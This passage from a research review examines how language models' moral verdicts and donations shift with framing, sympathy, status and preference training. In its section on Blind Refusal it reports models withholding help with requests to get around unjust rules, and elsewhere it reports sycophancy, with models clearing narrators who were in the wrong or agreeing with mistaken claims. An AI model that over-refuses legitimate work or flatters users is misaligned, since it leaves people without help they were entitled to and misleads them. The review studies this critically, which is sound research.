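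Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, ran ten experiments on 16 models, with 51,955 trials in total. In the basic experiment, the prompt told a model to imagine it had earned $5 and described either one hungry child, such as Rokia, a seven-year-old in Mali, or millions of hungry people. The model then chose a whole-dollar amount to give. The average gift across the models was $4.06 for the child and $3.79 for the millions.

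Raiyan reports the difference in standard deviations, a measure called Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\text{average for the described child} - \text{average for the statistics}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Here the difference is $0.27 and the standard deviation is about $1.22, so $d$ is 0.22. A positive $d$ means the child received more than the statistical victims did.

### How to compare models with people

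Lee and Feeley's average for people was $d = 0.10$, so Raiyan concludes that the effect in models is about twice as large. That comparison is unreliable, because $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers. People vary a great deal in how generous they are, whereas a model often gives the same answer repeatedly. This small spread can make $d$ large even when the difference in money is small.

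Kimi K2.5 had the largest effect of any model, with $d = 1.56$, but the difference was only $1.18. In the original experiment, the difference was $1.66 for people, a $d$ of roughly 0.9. When Raiyan asked models to reason first, Llama 3 70B reached a $d$ of 6.37 because it gave the child exactly $5 almost every time.

Individual models' results are also less stable than the reported range of 1.56 to −0.85 suggests. Raiyan tested every model at two settings, one with almost no randomness and one with more. The table gives $d$ for all trials together and for each setting.

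| Model | Described child | Statistics | $d$, all trials | Almost no randomness | More randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | no spread |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
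| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

GPT-5.2 seems to favor the statistical victims most, but it favored the child when it answered with almost no randomness. GPT-OSS-120B switched the opposite way, from the child to the statistical victims. Llama 3 70B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3 favored the child at both settings, so their preference is easier to believe. Two other models gave $5 to everyone, so any preference they had could not show.

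Even the pooled figure of 0.22 is uncertain. In an appendix, the figure is 0.24 for trials with almost no randomness and 0.10 for trials with more. More than three quarters of the trials had more, so the weighted average should be well below 0.22. The overall effect is probably small and positive, and the differences between models are larger than the average effect.

### What makes the described child attractive

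The description of Rokia, unlike the statistics, includes the information that a donation would help to feed her, educate her and give her basic medical care. A model might give more because of that information. Small and Loewenstein avoided this problem in their experiment with a needy family, but none of Raiyan's experiments avoids it completely.

One of them comes closer by describing a single child in six increasingly detailed ways. Adding an age to "a child" raised donations by 38 cents, the largest increase of any step. Adding her sex, name and home town then lowered them to $3.27. Only a full story, with her braids and her little brother, brought them back up to $3.62. A name alone clearly doesn't make these models give more. The full story also mentions that she weighs only 28 pounds, so it makes her need more serious as well as more vivid.

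The effect also doesn't depend on there being only one child. This differs from what the psychologists Kogut and Ritov had found in people, where description helped a single victim but not a group. When each child had a full story, the models gave eight sick children almost the same amount as one ($3.59 and $3.60).

Models and people also reacted differently to a lesson about the effect. Small and colleagues told some donors that people respond more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Donations for the girl fell from $2.83 to $1.36, close to the amount given to the statistical victims, which barely changed. When Raiyan gave models the same lesson, they gave the child just as much as before but gave the statistical victims 18 cents less, so the gap grew from 36 to 54 cents. The only thing the two results have in common is that total giving fell, although Raiyan describes the models'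 result as a close match to the human one.

### Reasoning before giving

Small and colleagues expected careful thought to reduce the influence of a described victim, and it did in people. Raiyan tested this in models by asking them to think step by step before choosing an amount. Some received a general instruction, some had to think about the victims' feelings, and some had to use utilitarian reasoning about lives saved per dollar and total welfare.

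| Instruction | Described child | Statistics | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| General reasoning | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Reasoning about feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Utilitarian reasoning | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

General reasoning enlarged the gap between donations to the child and donations to the statistical victims from 17 to 42 cents. Utilitarian reasoning closed the gap by raising donations to both, by 15 cents for the child and 40 cents for the statistical victims.

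Raiyan suggests that a model told to think step by step builds a chain of emotional justifications that reinforce one another. No one has checked the reasoning texts for this. It is somewhat doubtful because the general instruction covered the impact of the donation, how many people it could help and the most effective use of the money, none of which is especially emotional. A more ordinary explanation is that a model asked about the impact of its donation can find an answer in Rokia's description but nothing comparable in the statistics. Utilitarian reasoning may work because it requires calculations that a touching description can't supply.

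### Why the settings give different answers

Differences between models can't fully explain why the jury and donation results differ, because three models took part in both experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the described child the full $5, but as a juror it became marginally harsher after hearing from the defendant. Kimi K2.5 showed the same contrast. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the child no extra money and became harsher as a juror after hearing a statement.

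Perhaps models set sympathy aside because they are playing a legal role. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, note that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings toward the parties. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o absorbed this official picture of judging from its training text. But they also told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a subject in a social science experiment, and it still followed the precedent and ignored sympathy. Raiyan's models had nearly the same role, as participants in a study, and many of them did respond to the described child. The title that a model receives therefore seems to matter less than the task. (Raiyan also asked the participants for their "genuine reactions", which comes close to inviting sympathy.)

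The better-supported explanation is that the task in the appeal was to apply a rule. The rule decided whether the conviction should stand, and Horvat's remorse was irrelevant to it. Donors had no rule to apply until the utilitarian instruction gave them a way to calculate the answer, and then the preference for the child disappeared. Raiyan's vaguer instruction, which told models that favoring described victims is irrational and that they should be consistent, was much less effective and left $d$ at 0.27. Chun and Elkins's finding that emotional wording hardly affects rule-governed decisions also fits this explanation. However, only the comparison with and without the utilitarian instruction adds a criterion while keeping the models and the case the same.

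The jurors may have decided as they did because they distrusted what defendants said in their own interest. A defendant has an obvious reason to seem frightened or sorry, just as the forum writers who defended themselves had a reason to seem blameless. A charity's description of a child gives much less cause for distrust. Distrust doesn't explain the appeal, where GPT-4o disregarded Horvat's regret even though it appeared in facts that both sides had agreed on. In the jury cases, admissions would produce the same pattern as distrust. An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by having a neighbor or a police report supply the same information.

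The form of the answer may also contribute, because a donor can express a slight preference by adding a dollar, while an appeals judge can only uphold or reverse. In the version where the judges reversed Horvat's conviction most often, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs. A slight preference for Horvat could have existed without changing any of those decisions.

Finally, generosity to Rokia harms nobody, whereas leniency toward a defendant may wrong a victim. If donors favored Rokia because nobody else needed the money, their preference for her should shrink once someone else does. Raiyan tested this by asking models to divide $5 among Rokia, a general fund for the millions affected, and themselves. They gave her $2.47 and the fund $1.28. That $1.19 gap is far larger than the 16-cent gap between models that read only about Rokia and models that read only about the fund. Raiyan nonetheless concludes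 that seeing both causes weakens the effect, because the average donation when models saw both lay between the averages when they saw only one. How the models divided the money is more relevant to a choice between competing claims.

The general fund is a weak rival for sympathy because none of the people it would help are described. The nurse on the ward is described, and an account can make her as sympathetic as the son, but her 18 patients appear only as a number, like the people the fund would help. Rules often protect people whom a story mentions only as a number or not at all. A model that favors described individuals could therefore lean toward the visitor who breaks the rule, even when the account states exactly how many patients the nurse has to look after.

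## Do models side with the rule or with the person it hurts?

Models mostly side with the rule at first, but shift partway toward the person it hurts when a description gives them a reason to. The evidence for this is indirect, because no published experiment seems to set a sympathetic rule-breaker against an unsympathetic enforcer while keeping the facts the same. In the ward example, such an experiment would tell the story four ways, with the son and the nurse each sympathetic or not, and ask each time who was at fault. Researchers have instead given models reasons to break a rule, asked them to help someone get around one, and changed the standing of the two parties to a dispute.

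### Reasons to break a rule

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, by Adrian Sauter and Mona Schirmer, introduces Contextual MoralChoice, a set of 302 dilemmas. Each one gives a model a reason to break a moral rule such as "do not kill", "do not break the law" or "do your duty". In one, a criminal gang is holding hostages at an unknown location, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The model has to choose whether to do so.

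GPT-4o then wrote up to three new versions of each dilemma. The consequentialist version of the hostage case adds that the killing could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. In the emotional version the hostages scream and plead on a recording, and in the relational version they become "your family".

Sauter and Schirmer measure the effect as a contextual preference shift, or CPS:

$$\text{CPS} = p(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{context}) - p(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{base})$$

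Each probability is a share of 60 answers, from three phrasings of the question, each asked ten times with the two options in each order. In an invented example, a model chooses to kill the leader in 12 of 60 answers to the base version (0.20) and in 21 of 60 after reading about the screams (0.35), a shift of +0.15. The model still refuses in most answers, so this change would not count as a flip. A change from 29 answers to 32 would count as one, although the shift is just +0.05.

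In the base versions, 19 of the 22 models usually kept the rule. With added context, nearly all became more likely to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The table gives the average shift in percentage points across models for three of the ten rules.

| Rule | Consequentialist | Emotional | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not kill | 10.1 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Do not break the law | 10.5 | 7.3 | 4.5 |
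| Do your duty | 7.9 | 8.5 | 6.2 |

Shifts of this size usually don't change which side a model takes. On the 108 dilemmas that have all three added versions, OpenAI's models broke the rule 29% of the time without context and about 39% of the time with consequentialist context, which affected them most. But DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 reversed many of their choices when the context was emotional or consequentialist, even though they had been decisive in the base versions.

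### What the shift could mean

Rewording alone might produce some of this shift. Sauter and Schirmer did not test a version with an irrelevant detail. Most of these models start with a low probability of breaking the rule, and anything that makes a model's choice less certain will push that probability up toward 50%. If that were the whole explanation, a model that already broke the rule half the time would show no average shift, but the lines that Sauter and Schirmer fitted across the 22 models predict that it would still shift by about 10 points with consequentialist context and about 5 with each of the other contexts.

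I would put more weight on a different problem, which is that every addition favors breaking the rule.

No version gives the gang's leader a family or describes what happens when people ignore the rule. The results therefore can't show whether models lean toward breaking rules or toward whichever side gets the extra sentence. An earlier dataset, *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), is more balanced because its cases about rules such as "no cutting in line" vary both who benefits from breaking the rule and who is harmed. But those are changes to the facts, which ought to affect the verdict.

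The same objection applies to the consequentialist and relational versions here, so only the emotional ones come close to role framing. Even in those, emotion doesn't always shift judgments in the same direction. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that, in tests of seven models, positive emotions such as pride made a situation more acceptable and negative ones such as fear made it less so. These shifts reversed up to 20% of yes/no judgments. In the hostage case, however, the added distress makes the killing more acceptable, presumably because the people in distress are the ones the killing would save.

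Breaking the rule can also mean siding with an enforcer. In one dilemma, the choice is whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform to prevent harm. After reading about the good consequences of a ban, some models went from never choosing it to always choosing it. A mention of "sleepless nights and anxiety" had the same effect on some GPT-4 and Claude models. These are positive shifts, meaning moves toward breaking the moral rule, so the ban must be the rule-breaking act. The models that shifted toward it therefore moved toward the enforcer.

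### People and newer models

Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, most of them young Europeans. Each person saw only one version of any dilemma. In the base versions, people chose to break the rule 57% of the time, more often than most models did. Adding context shifted people's choices by similar amounts: 8.3 points for consequentialist context, 10.5 for emotional and 12.2 for relational.

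That is roughly the reverse of the order for the models, which responded most to consequences. But the margins of error for the three human figures overlap heavily, so the human order could be due to chance. The instructions also told people to go with their gut feeling, which probably made them weigh consequences less than they normally would.

People and models differed more clearly when a dilemma contained an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians are at risk. In these cases, all three kinds of context changed people's judgments a lot but barely changed the models'. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that training models to follow instructions also makes them defer to instructions inside a story. The pattern comes from a few dilemmas rather than a separate experiment, but these dilemmas present an enforcer's position more clearly than the rest of their work does.

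Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic keep the rule more often than their predecessors and respond less to context, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models respond more. GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the test, shifted by 5.3 points for consequentialist context, 3.7 for emotional and 4.7 for relational. Switching on its step-by-step reasoning changed these figures by less than 1.5 points. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not have continued. (Developers can also adjust this sensitivity inside a model, a remedy that a later section covers.)

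### Asking for help against a bad rule

Models mostly don't help when someone asks how to get around a bad rule, although a model that sided with the person against the rule should. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used a language model to write 1,290 requests for help with breaking a rule. In one, a journalist wants to get around an authoritarian government's censorship.

Most of the rules are indefensible in the user's situation because the authority behind the rule is illegitimate, the rule is unjust or absurd, someone is applying it unfairly, or the user has a compelling reason for an exception. An automated check removed cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule. The other requests concern fair rules and serve as a comparison. Pattison and colleagues collected responses from 18 model configurations across seven families and used GPT-5.4 to classify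 the responses.

| Share of responses in which the model ... | Fair rule | Indefensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| gave help that the user could act on | 4.2% | 24.6% |
| considered whether the rule deserved obedience | 4.5% | 57.5% |

Models distinguish between good and bad rules by about 20 percentage points, but they still withheld help in 14,650 of 19,430 responses about indefensible rules. Pattison and colleagues call all of these refusals, although many are what they term deflections, which offer sympathy, general information or a legal route instead of the help requested. A legal route is good advice for some users, so the total overstates how often models refused outright.

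Models helped only slightly more often when they considered the rule's merits. The published percentages imply that they helped in about 26% of the responses that did so and about 23% of those that didn't. GPT-5.4 judged that 57.5% of responses considered the merits, but it made that judgment more readily than two human reviewers, so the figure is probably too high and the comparison somewhat less reliable. Even so, more than half of the refusals discuss the problem with the rule, which makes "blind" an odd word for them.

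Some of the caution has a reasonable basis. Another automated check found that 57.4% of the requests about indefensible rules called for potentially dangerous knowledge, often about computer or physical security. But models also withheld help with the other requests 59.6% of the time.

Models also varied widely in how often they helped. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of requests about indefensible rules, but also with 33.5% of those about fair ones, so much of its help was indiscriminate. The five GPT-5.4 configurations helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of requests about indefensible rules, and reasoning made almost no difference (9.7% with it, 9.9% without).

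A model could think a rule unjust and still decline to help someone break it, just as Batson's supervisors could favor a worker and still call the favor unfair. A refusal therefore doesn't mean the model has judged against the user. Timing may also matter, since these users ask for help before they act, while the narrators in the moral sycophancy tests ask about something they have already done. Models often cleared those narrators even when they were in the wrong. The same model might refuse to help the son slip past the ward desk, then tell him afterward that he had done nothing wrong.

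### Thinking it over

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether models would depart from a harmful rule if they thought longer about whom it hurts. Reasoning instead moved two of the three models, all fairly small and downloadable, toward the rule.

His main set of scenarios could not settle the question because the rule in them usually protects people, so favoring the rule and avoiding harm would lead to the same choice. He therefore built 264 more scenarios in which a written rule requires approval before acting, and waiting for approval would let an imminent loss fall on someone who isn't there. The model can follow the rule and let the loss happen, or openly break the rule and prevent it, gaining nothing for itself. It can also log the request and contact the approver, which follows the rule but is too late to prevent the loss. He kept a scenario only if two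 other models, from different companies, agreed that following the rule was the more harmful choice.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave a usable choice both with and without reasoning in 258 scenarios.

| Choice | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 27 | 84 |
| Contact the approver | 91 | 109 |
| Break the rule and prevent the loss | 140 | 65 |

In 44 scenarios the model switched directly between following the rule and breaking it, and 42 of those switches were toward following it. In the main scenarios, where the rule usually protects people, the figure was 74 of 76. The model therefore almost always switched toward the rule, whether the rule prevented harm or caused it, which is the best evidence that the reasoning tracked the rule. When Reblitz-Richardson asked the model separately which action was right, its answer matched the choice it had made after reasoning,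 rather than the one before, in 25 of the 31 cases where the two could be distinguished.

For the other two models, he compared reasoning about the stakes with restating the situation at similar length. Reasoning lowered OLMo-3-7B's probability of breaking the rule by 7.6 percentage points and raised its probability of following it by 12.3. Llama-3.1-8B also became less likely to break the rule, by 5.0 points, but it became more likely to contact the approver and slightly less likely to follow the rule and let the loss happen. Llama broke the rule 85% of the time at the start, so even after reasoning it sided with the absent person about 80% of the time.

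These scenarios all involve approval rules, which a careful reasoner might have good reason to respect because the person whose approval is missing may know something the model doesn't. A rule about visiting hours gives less reason to suspect this. It is also unclear what most people would do. Reblitz-Richardson, the only human to review the scenarios, chose to break the rule in nine of the ten he checked.

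The results fit the war-crimes appeal, in which GPT-4o treated the two defendants alike even after Posner and Saran told it to consider sympathy. They also don't contradict the shifts in Contextual MoralChoice, where context moved models away from a rule that most of them still followed. In the present results, reasoning moved two models back toward a rule they had often broken.

### A surgeon and a painter

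Enforcers and the people they restrain often differ in status, and that difference alone can affect a model's verdict. Lee (2026), in *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, tested six models from different developers, with 200 runs for each version of a dispute. In the simplest dispute, two people have the same eye injury and each blames the other. When neither person's occupation was given, all six models treated the two equally in every run.

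Lee then made one of them a surgeon and the other a painter. Grok blamed the painter in 193 runs, Qwen in 171 and Gemini in 146. Claude, GPT and Llama still treated the two equally in nearly every run. Lee explains that a swinging brush is a plausible cause of an eye injury, while a surgeon's steady hands make an accident seem less likely. If so, the models used the job titles as evidence about what had happened. The titles are weak evidence, since the account of the dispute doesn't mention anyone painting.

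### A student, a professor and a medical report

Lee's most relevant experiment uses a five-turn dispute between a student and a professor, each of whom claims that the other struck first. One has a bruised face and an official medical report, while the other claims to have a broken foot but has no documentation. The student and professor swap these roles between the two versions. Lee recorded whether each response gave protective guidance, such as a referral to counseling, to one party or to both.

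| Model | Student has report: student only / professor only / both | Professor has report: student only / professor only / both |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61 / 0 / 139 | 2 / 95 / 103 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 130 / 0 / 63 | 0 / 3 / 196 |
| Qwen3 235B | 144 / 1 / 55 | 2 / 44 / 154 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 / 2 / 148 | 10 / 0 / 190 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 / 0 / 200 | 0 / 0 / 200 |
| Grok 4.5 | 2 / 0 / 198 | 0 / 0 / 200 |

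(GPT's rows add up to less than 200 because Lee excluded eight malformed responses.)

When Claude and Qwen protected only one person, they nearly always chose the one with the report, though Qwen did this much more often for the student. GPT protected only the student in 130 runs when the student had the report, but almost always protected both when the professor had it. Llama never protected only the professor when the professor had the report. Gemini and Grok protected both people almost regardless of who had the report.

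Lee concludes that the same evidence can work in opposite directions depending on its holder's standing, so that a report can't simply add a fixed weight to one side. This dispute doesn't establish that. Let $m$ be the share of runs that protect only the student minus the share that protect only the professor. If being the student adds a fixed pull $s$ toward the student, and the report adds a fixed pull $d$ toward whoever holds it, then

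$$m_{\text{student has report}} = s + d, \qquad m_{\text{professor has report}} = s - d$$

For GPT, the two values of $m$ are about 67 and −2 percentage points, which gives $s \approx 33$ and $d \approx 34$. These two pulls add up when the student has the report and cancel when the professor has it. The same calculation gives a positive $d$ for Claude (39), Qwen (46) and Llama (10), so in all four models the report helps its holder. Claude is the only one with a slight pull toward the professor ($s \approx -8$). Two pulls can reproduce any two results, so the calculation doesn't prove that the pulls are fixed. To test that, Lee would need a version in which neither party has a report.

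A separate experiment gives better evidence for Lee's conclusion. After a disaster, a model must give the last sleeping bag to someone with a stiff hand or someone with ringing in the ears. Llama chose the person with the stiff hand in 198 of 200 runs, and in all 200 when that person also had a medical report. When Lee described that person as a surgeon and the other as a nurse, the number fell to 33, and adding the report lowered it to 2. So the report did no harm alone but seemed to count against its holder when the occupations were also given. Claude's choices also didn't fit a simple sum of the effects of each detail, though mainly because it refused to choose in 194 runs when it had the report without the occupations. Three of the other models were consistent with giving each detail a fixed weight. Gemini always made the same choice, so Lee could not test it.

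Lee acknowledges another limitation of the student–professor dispute. The person with the medical report always has a bruised face too, so models could be favoring that person because of the visible injury and not the report. Protecting both people may also be sensible, since a student with a broken foot still needs protection when the professor has a medical report. And advice about whom to protect doesn't establish who was at fault.

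In the ward case, a model that tends to favor the weaker party, as GPT does, could side with either the nurse or the son, depending on which side of the nurse's position the account mentions. She has authority over the son, as a professor has over a student, but she is also a lone employee on a night shift facing a man who has ignored her refusal.

People may lean the other way. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) had 50 people judge real disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. They found several biases in favor of the merchants, who usually have more resources and know the platform's rules better. Some participants also saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, which reduced most of these biases but strengthened a few. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves from real moderators' judgments, so the experiment shows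 how people respond to advice labeled as AI-generated, not which side a model would take.

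## What could produce these shifts in a language model?

Several mechanisms could make a model's verdict depend on how a conflict is told, and the evidence doesn't single out one. It weakens the most common explanation, that models side with users because human raters reward them for it. Models tend to accept the premises of a user's story before training on human ratings begins, although later training makes their answers much warmer.

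### Five explanations

Suppose a model sides with the son when he tells the ward story and with the nurse when she tells it.

The model could be inferring facts from the way the conflict is told. People who are in the wrong may tell their stories differently from people who are in the right, so the telling could be evidence about what happened and who is asking. If this inference causes the shifts, they should disappear once the prompt establishes that the telling carries no such information.

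Base rates could have the same effect. Models learn from text that includes forum posts and the verdicts on them. If most of those verdicts clear the poster, "not at fault" is a good guess about any narrator. If models learn this pattern, they would clear narrators most often in text that looks like a forum post, whether or not the narrator is the user.

Most researchers attribute these shifts to preference training. Raters may reward answers that take the user's side, and the model learns to give more of them. If so, verdicts should favor the user rather than the protagonist, and this tendency should appear or grow sharply when preference training begins.

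A simpler possibility is that the models are just keeping the story's point of view. Base models, which are trained only to continue text, tend to do this. If chat models retain the tendency, their judgments should favor the protagonist even when the user is the protagonist's opponent, and base models should show the effect too.

Or emotional tone alone might cause the shifts. If so, an unrelated sad paragraph before a neutral account would change verdicts about as much as a sad telling does.

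### How much a telling reveals

Inference and base rates fit into one formula. Let $R$ mean that the narrator is in the right, $W$ that the narrator is in the wrong, and $T$ that the narrator tells the story in a particular way. Then

$$\frac{P(R \mid T)}{P(W \mid T)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(W)} \times \frac{P(T \mid R)}{P(T \mid W)}$$

The first fraction on the right-hand side is the base rate. The second is how much more often people in the right tell their stories this way than people in the wrong do. In an invented example, 70% of narrators are in the right, and 80% of them tell a sympathetic story, compared with 60% of narrators in the wrong. A sympathetic telling raises the probability that the narrator is in the right from 70% to only 76%. Such a telling is weak evidence because nearly everyone tells a story that favors themselves.

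The base rate matters more in this example. A model that judges the son's post and the nurse's post separately, and always picks the likelier verdict, will clear both. It would get the highest possible score for moral sycophancy without favoring users at all. The forum does seem to lean toward clearing posters. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the ELEPHANT paper, cites research showing that the forum clears a disproportionate share of them.

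Some earlier results look like inference. Models treated "surgeon" and "painter" as evidence about who had caused an injury, and they became harsher on narrators who insisted they had done nothing wrong. But inference can't explain the "Me" experiment, where the label carried no information about a visible attack and still made Llama worse at naming the attacker.

Information about the user can also change a model's answers in ways that inference wouldn't justify. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages containing claims that often needed correction or qualification. Putting a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A profile may be a good reason to change the tone of an answer, but it doesn't make a mistaken claim correct. *Don't Blame The Preferences*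 (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) also cites a Bayesian analysis in which Atwell and colleagues argue that rational updating doesn't fully explain sycophancy.

### What raters reward

Cheng and colleagues looked for a cause in preference datasets, which record which of two answers a rater preferred. They took pairs of answers to 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets, and 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset for training models to be helpful and harmless. They scored every answer for the same three features they had measured in models.

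| Share of answers that ... | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| validated the user's feelings | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| avoided direct guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| accepted the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

Raters had a slight but statistically significant preference for each of two features, validation and indirectness. They showed no preference for answers that accepted the user's framing, which is the feature closest to role framing. Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference training rewards social sycophancy, but their data support this only for validation and indirectness. They did not measure whether raters prefer a verdict in the user's favor.

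Validation is also unreliable evidence that a model has taken sides. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes these scorers for counting warmth as sycophancy. A model can tell the son that his worry about his mother is understandable and still say that he should have stayed out of the ward.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid some of this problem by first classifying the user's claim, for example as valid, invalid or contested. They then take the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user and subtract the share in which it agreed less.

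| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The two datasets in the last row differ widely. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers from two models, users clearly preferred answers that agreed with moral claims that deserved correction. In Community Alignment, which collects judgments from five countries to study differences in values, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. So preference data can reward siding with a user who is in the wrong, but this depends on the raters and their task.

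### What changes at each stage of training

A small preference among raters could still have a large effect, because preference training pushes a model repeatedly in the same direction. Measuring the model before and after this training tests the idea directly. Yang and colleagues did this with three small model families whose developers have released a copy from each training stage. Instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations, comes between the base model and preference training.

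Three tests of sycophancy across the three model families gave nine comparisons. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Every model's score after instruction tuning was already at least 92% of its score after preference training.

Separately from those nine comparisons, they gave each model the paired forum posts from ELEPHANT. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model found neither narrator at fault.

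| Stage | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1 | 98.6 | 76.3 |
| After instruction tuning | 71.0 | 81.1 | 97.5 |
| After preference training | 47.0 | 87.6 | 99.4 |
| Final version | 60.5 | 87.5 | 99.7 |

These numbers are weak evidence of how a model judges a conflict. Yang and colleagues warn that the base models give nearly every post the same label. The finished Tülu model does the same, clearing 99.4% of the posters whom the forum had condemned. OLMo's base model cleared nearly everyone, while SmolLM3's blamed nearly everyone, which is the opposite of what forum base rates would predict. A tendency to repeat one label explains both results better than a shared tendency to clear people.

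Free-text answers are more informative. Among coherent answers to open requests for advice, the three base models accepted the user's framing 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 63% for people and 82% to 96% for the finished models. This is the best evidence for continuation, because the habit is present before a model has learned to serve users. The evidence is still imperfect, because the figures exclude more than half of the base models' answers as incoherent or off the point, and an answer that simply addresses the question counts as accepting its premise.

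Emotional validation, by contrast, rose from 37–47% in the base models to 65–84% after instruction tuning. Preference training then made OLMo more validating but less accepting of the poster's framing. On posts that the forum had condemned, validation rose from 74% to 88%, while acceptance of the framing fell from 88% to 71%.

The title *Don't Blame The Preferences* is stronger than the evidence supports. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote much of the text used for instruction tuning, so raters' preferences may reach a small model through the examples it learns to imitate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that their results may not hold for larger models.

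### A bad smell before a dilemma

Emotional tone is the easiest explanation to test separately, because an experimenter can add emotional material without changing the story. For *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short texts and 30 pictures, each set divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A pleasant text might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They removed extreme events, such as a death in the family, that could excuse someone from ordinary duties.

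They gave GPT-4.1 and three small models the texts, each followed by one of three kinds of moral question. In the first kind, the model chose what to do in a short scenario. Some scenarios had an obviously better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run rather than ignoring them. After an unpleasant text, Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the better option fell by an average of 30 percentage points.

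At least 21 points of Llama's 30-point drop came simply from having an extra story in the prompt. In every model, an unpleasant text lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than a neutral one did. Pictures had similar but weaker effects.

By contrast, mood clearly mattered when models judged other people's behavior in 500 everyday situations, at least for Gemma 3 4B. Unpleasant texts raised its probability of answering "It's wrong" by 48 percentage points over no text and 53 points over a neutral one.

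The third set consisted of 250 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", the material closest to role framing. The texts changed the probabilities of some verdicts by up to 28 points on average, but in no consistent direction across models. This inconsistency makes tone a poor explanation for verdicts that reliably favor whoever tells the story. The effects were also smaller for GPT-4.1 than for the small models.

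A model can draw inferences from a text even when the text is irrelevant to its task. In one case, after reading about a roommate who didn't value cleanliness, Qwen3 4B reasoned, "so maybe the user is in a bad mood", and considered what a person in that mood would be likely to do. Another mechanism, which Shaw and colleagues suggest, is that stories in the training text often use bad experiences to excuse bad behavior, so a model that predicts likely text will choose such behavior more often. Their experiment can't distinguish these possibilities from an effect of mood alone.

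### Bleak stories before a test

For *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 negative stories, 100 adapted from real murder cases and the rest about everyday wrongs such as deception and invasion of privacy. Ten models answered questions from Moral Scenarios, part of a widely used set of tests called MMLU, both with and without first reading such stories.

After first-person murder stories, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 49% and Mistral 7B's from 53% to 39%. The accuracy of a larger Nvidia model barely changed. Everyday stories also lowered several models' scores, and first-person stories lowered them more than third-person versions with the same content.

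The drops are too large to be sampling error if Yu and colleagues used the whole test, which has 895 questions according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU Moral Scenarios*. But it is unclear what the drops measure. Each question gives two very short scenarios, for instance about playing fetch with a dog, and asks in which of them the main character does something clearly wrong. The model must judge both scenarios and then choose which of four lettered options matches its pair of judgments. Models do much better when they judge the scenarios one at a time, so the score depends heavily on handling the format. A long story beforehand could make the format harder to handle without changing the model's moral judgment.

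The questions also refer to the main character as the one "who uses I/me/my". A first-person murder story adds another "I" to the prompt, and a model might confuse its narrator with the main character. This could explain why first-person stories disrupted judgments more, even if the model did not adopt the murderer's outlook. Yu and colleagues also found in their error analysis that models shifted in different directions. Some became more tolerant of wrongdoing, while others began to condemn harmless behavior.

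Yu and colleagues compare the stories only with no story. The most important missing comparison is with a long, neutral text. In a different test, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that long analytical text slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. Length therefore doesn't always make models worse, but it might in Yu and colleagues' test, which has an awkward format.

### Neurons and the vocabulary of a dilemma

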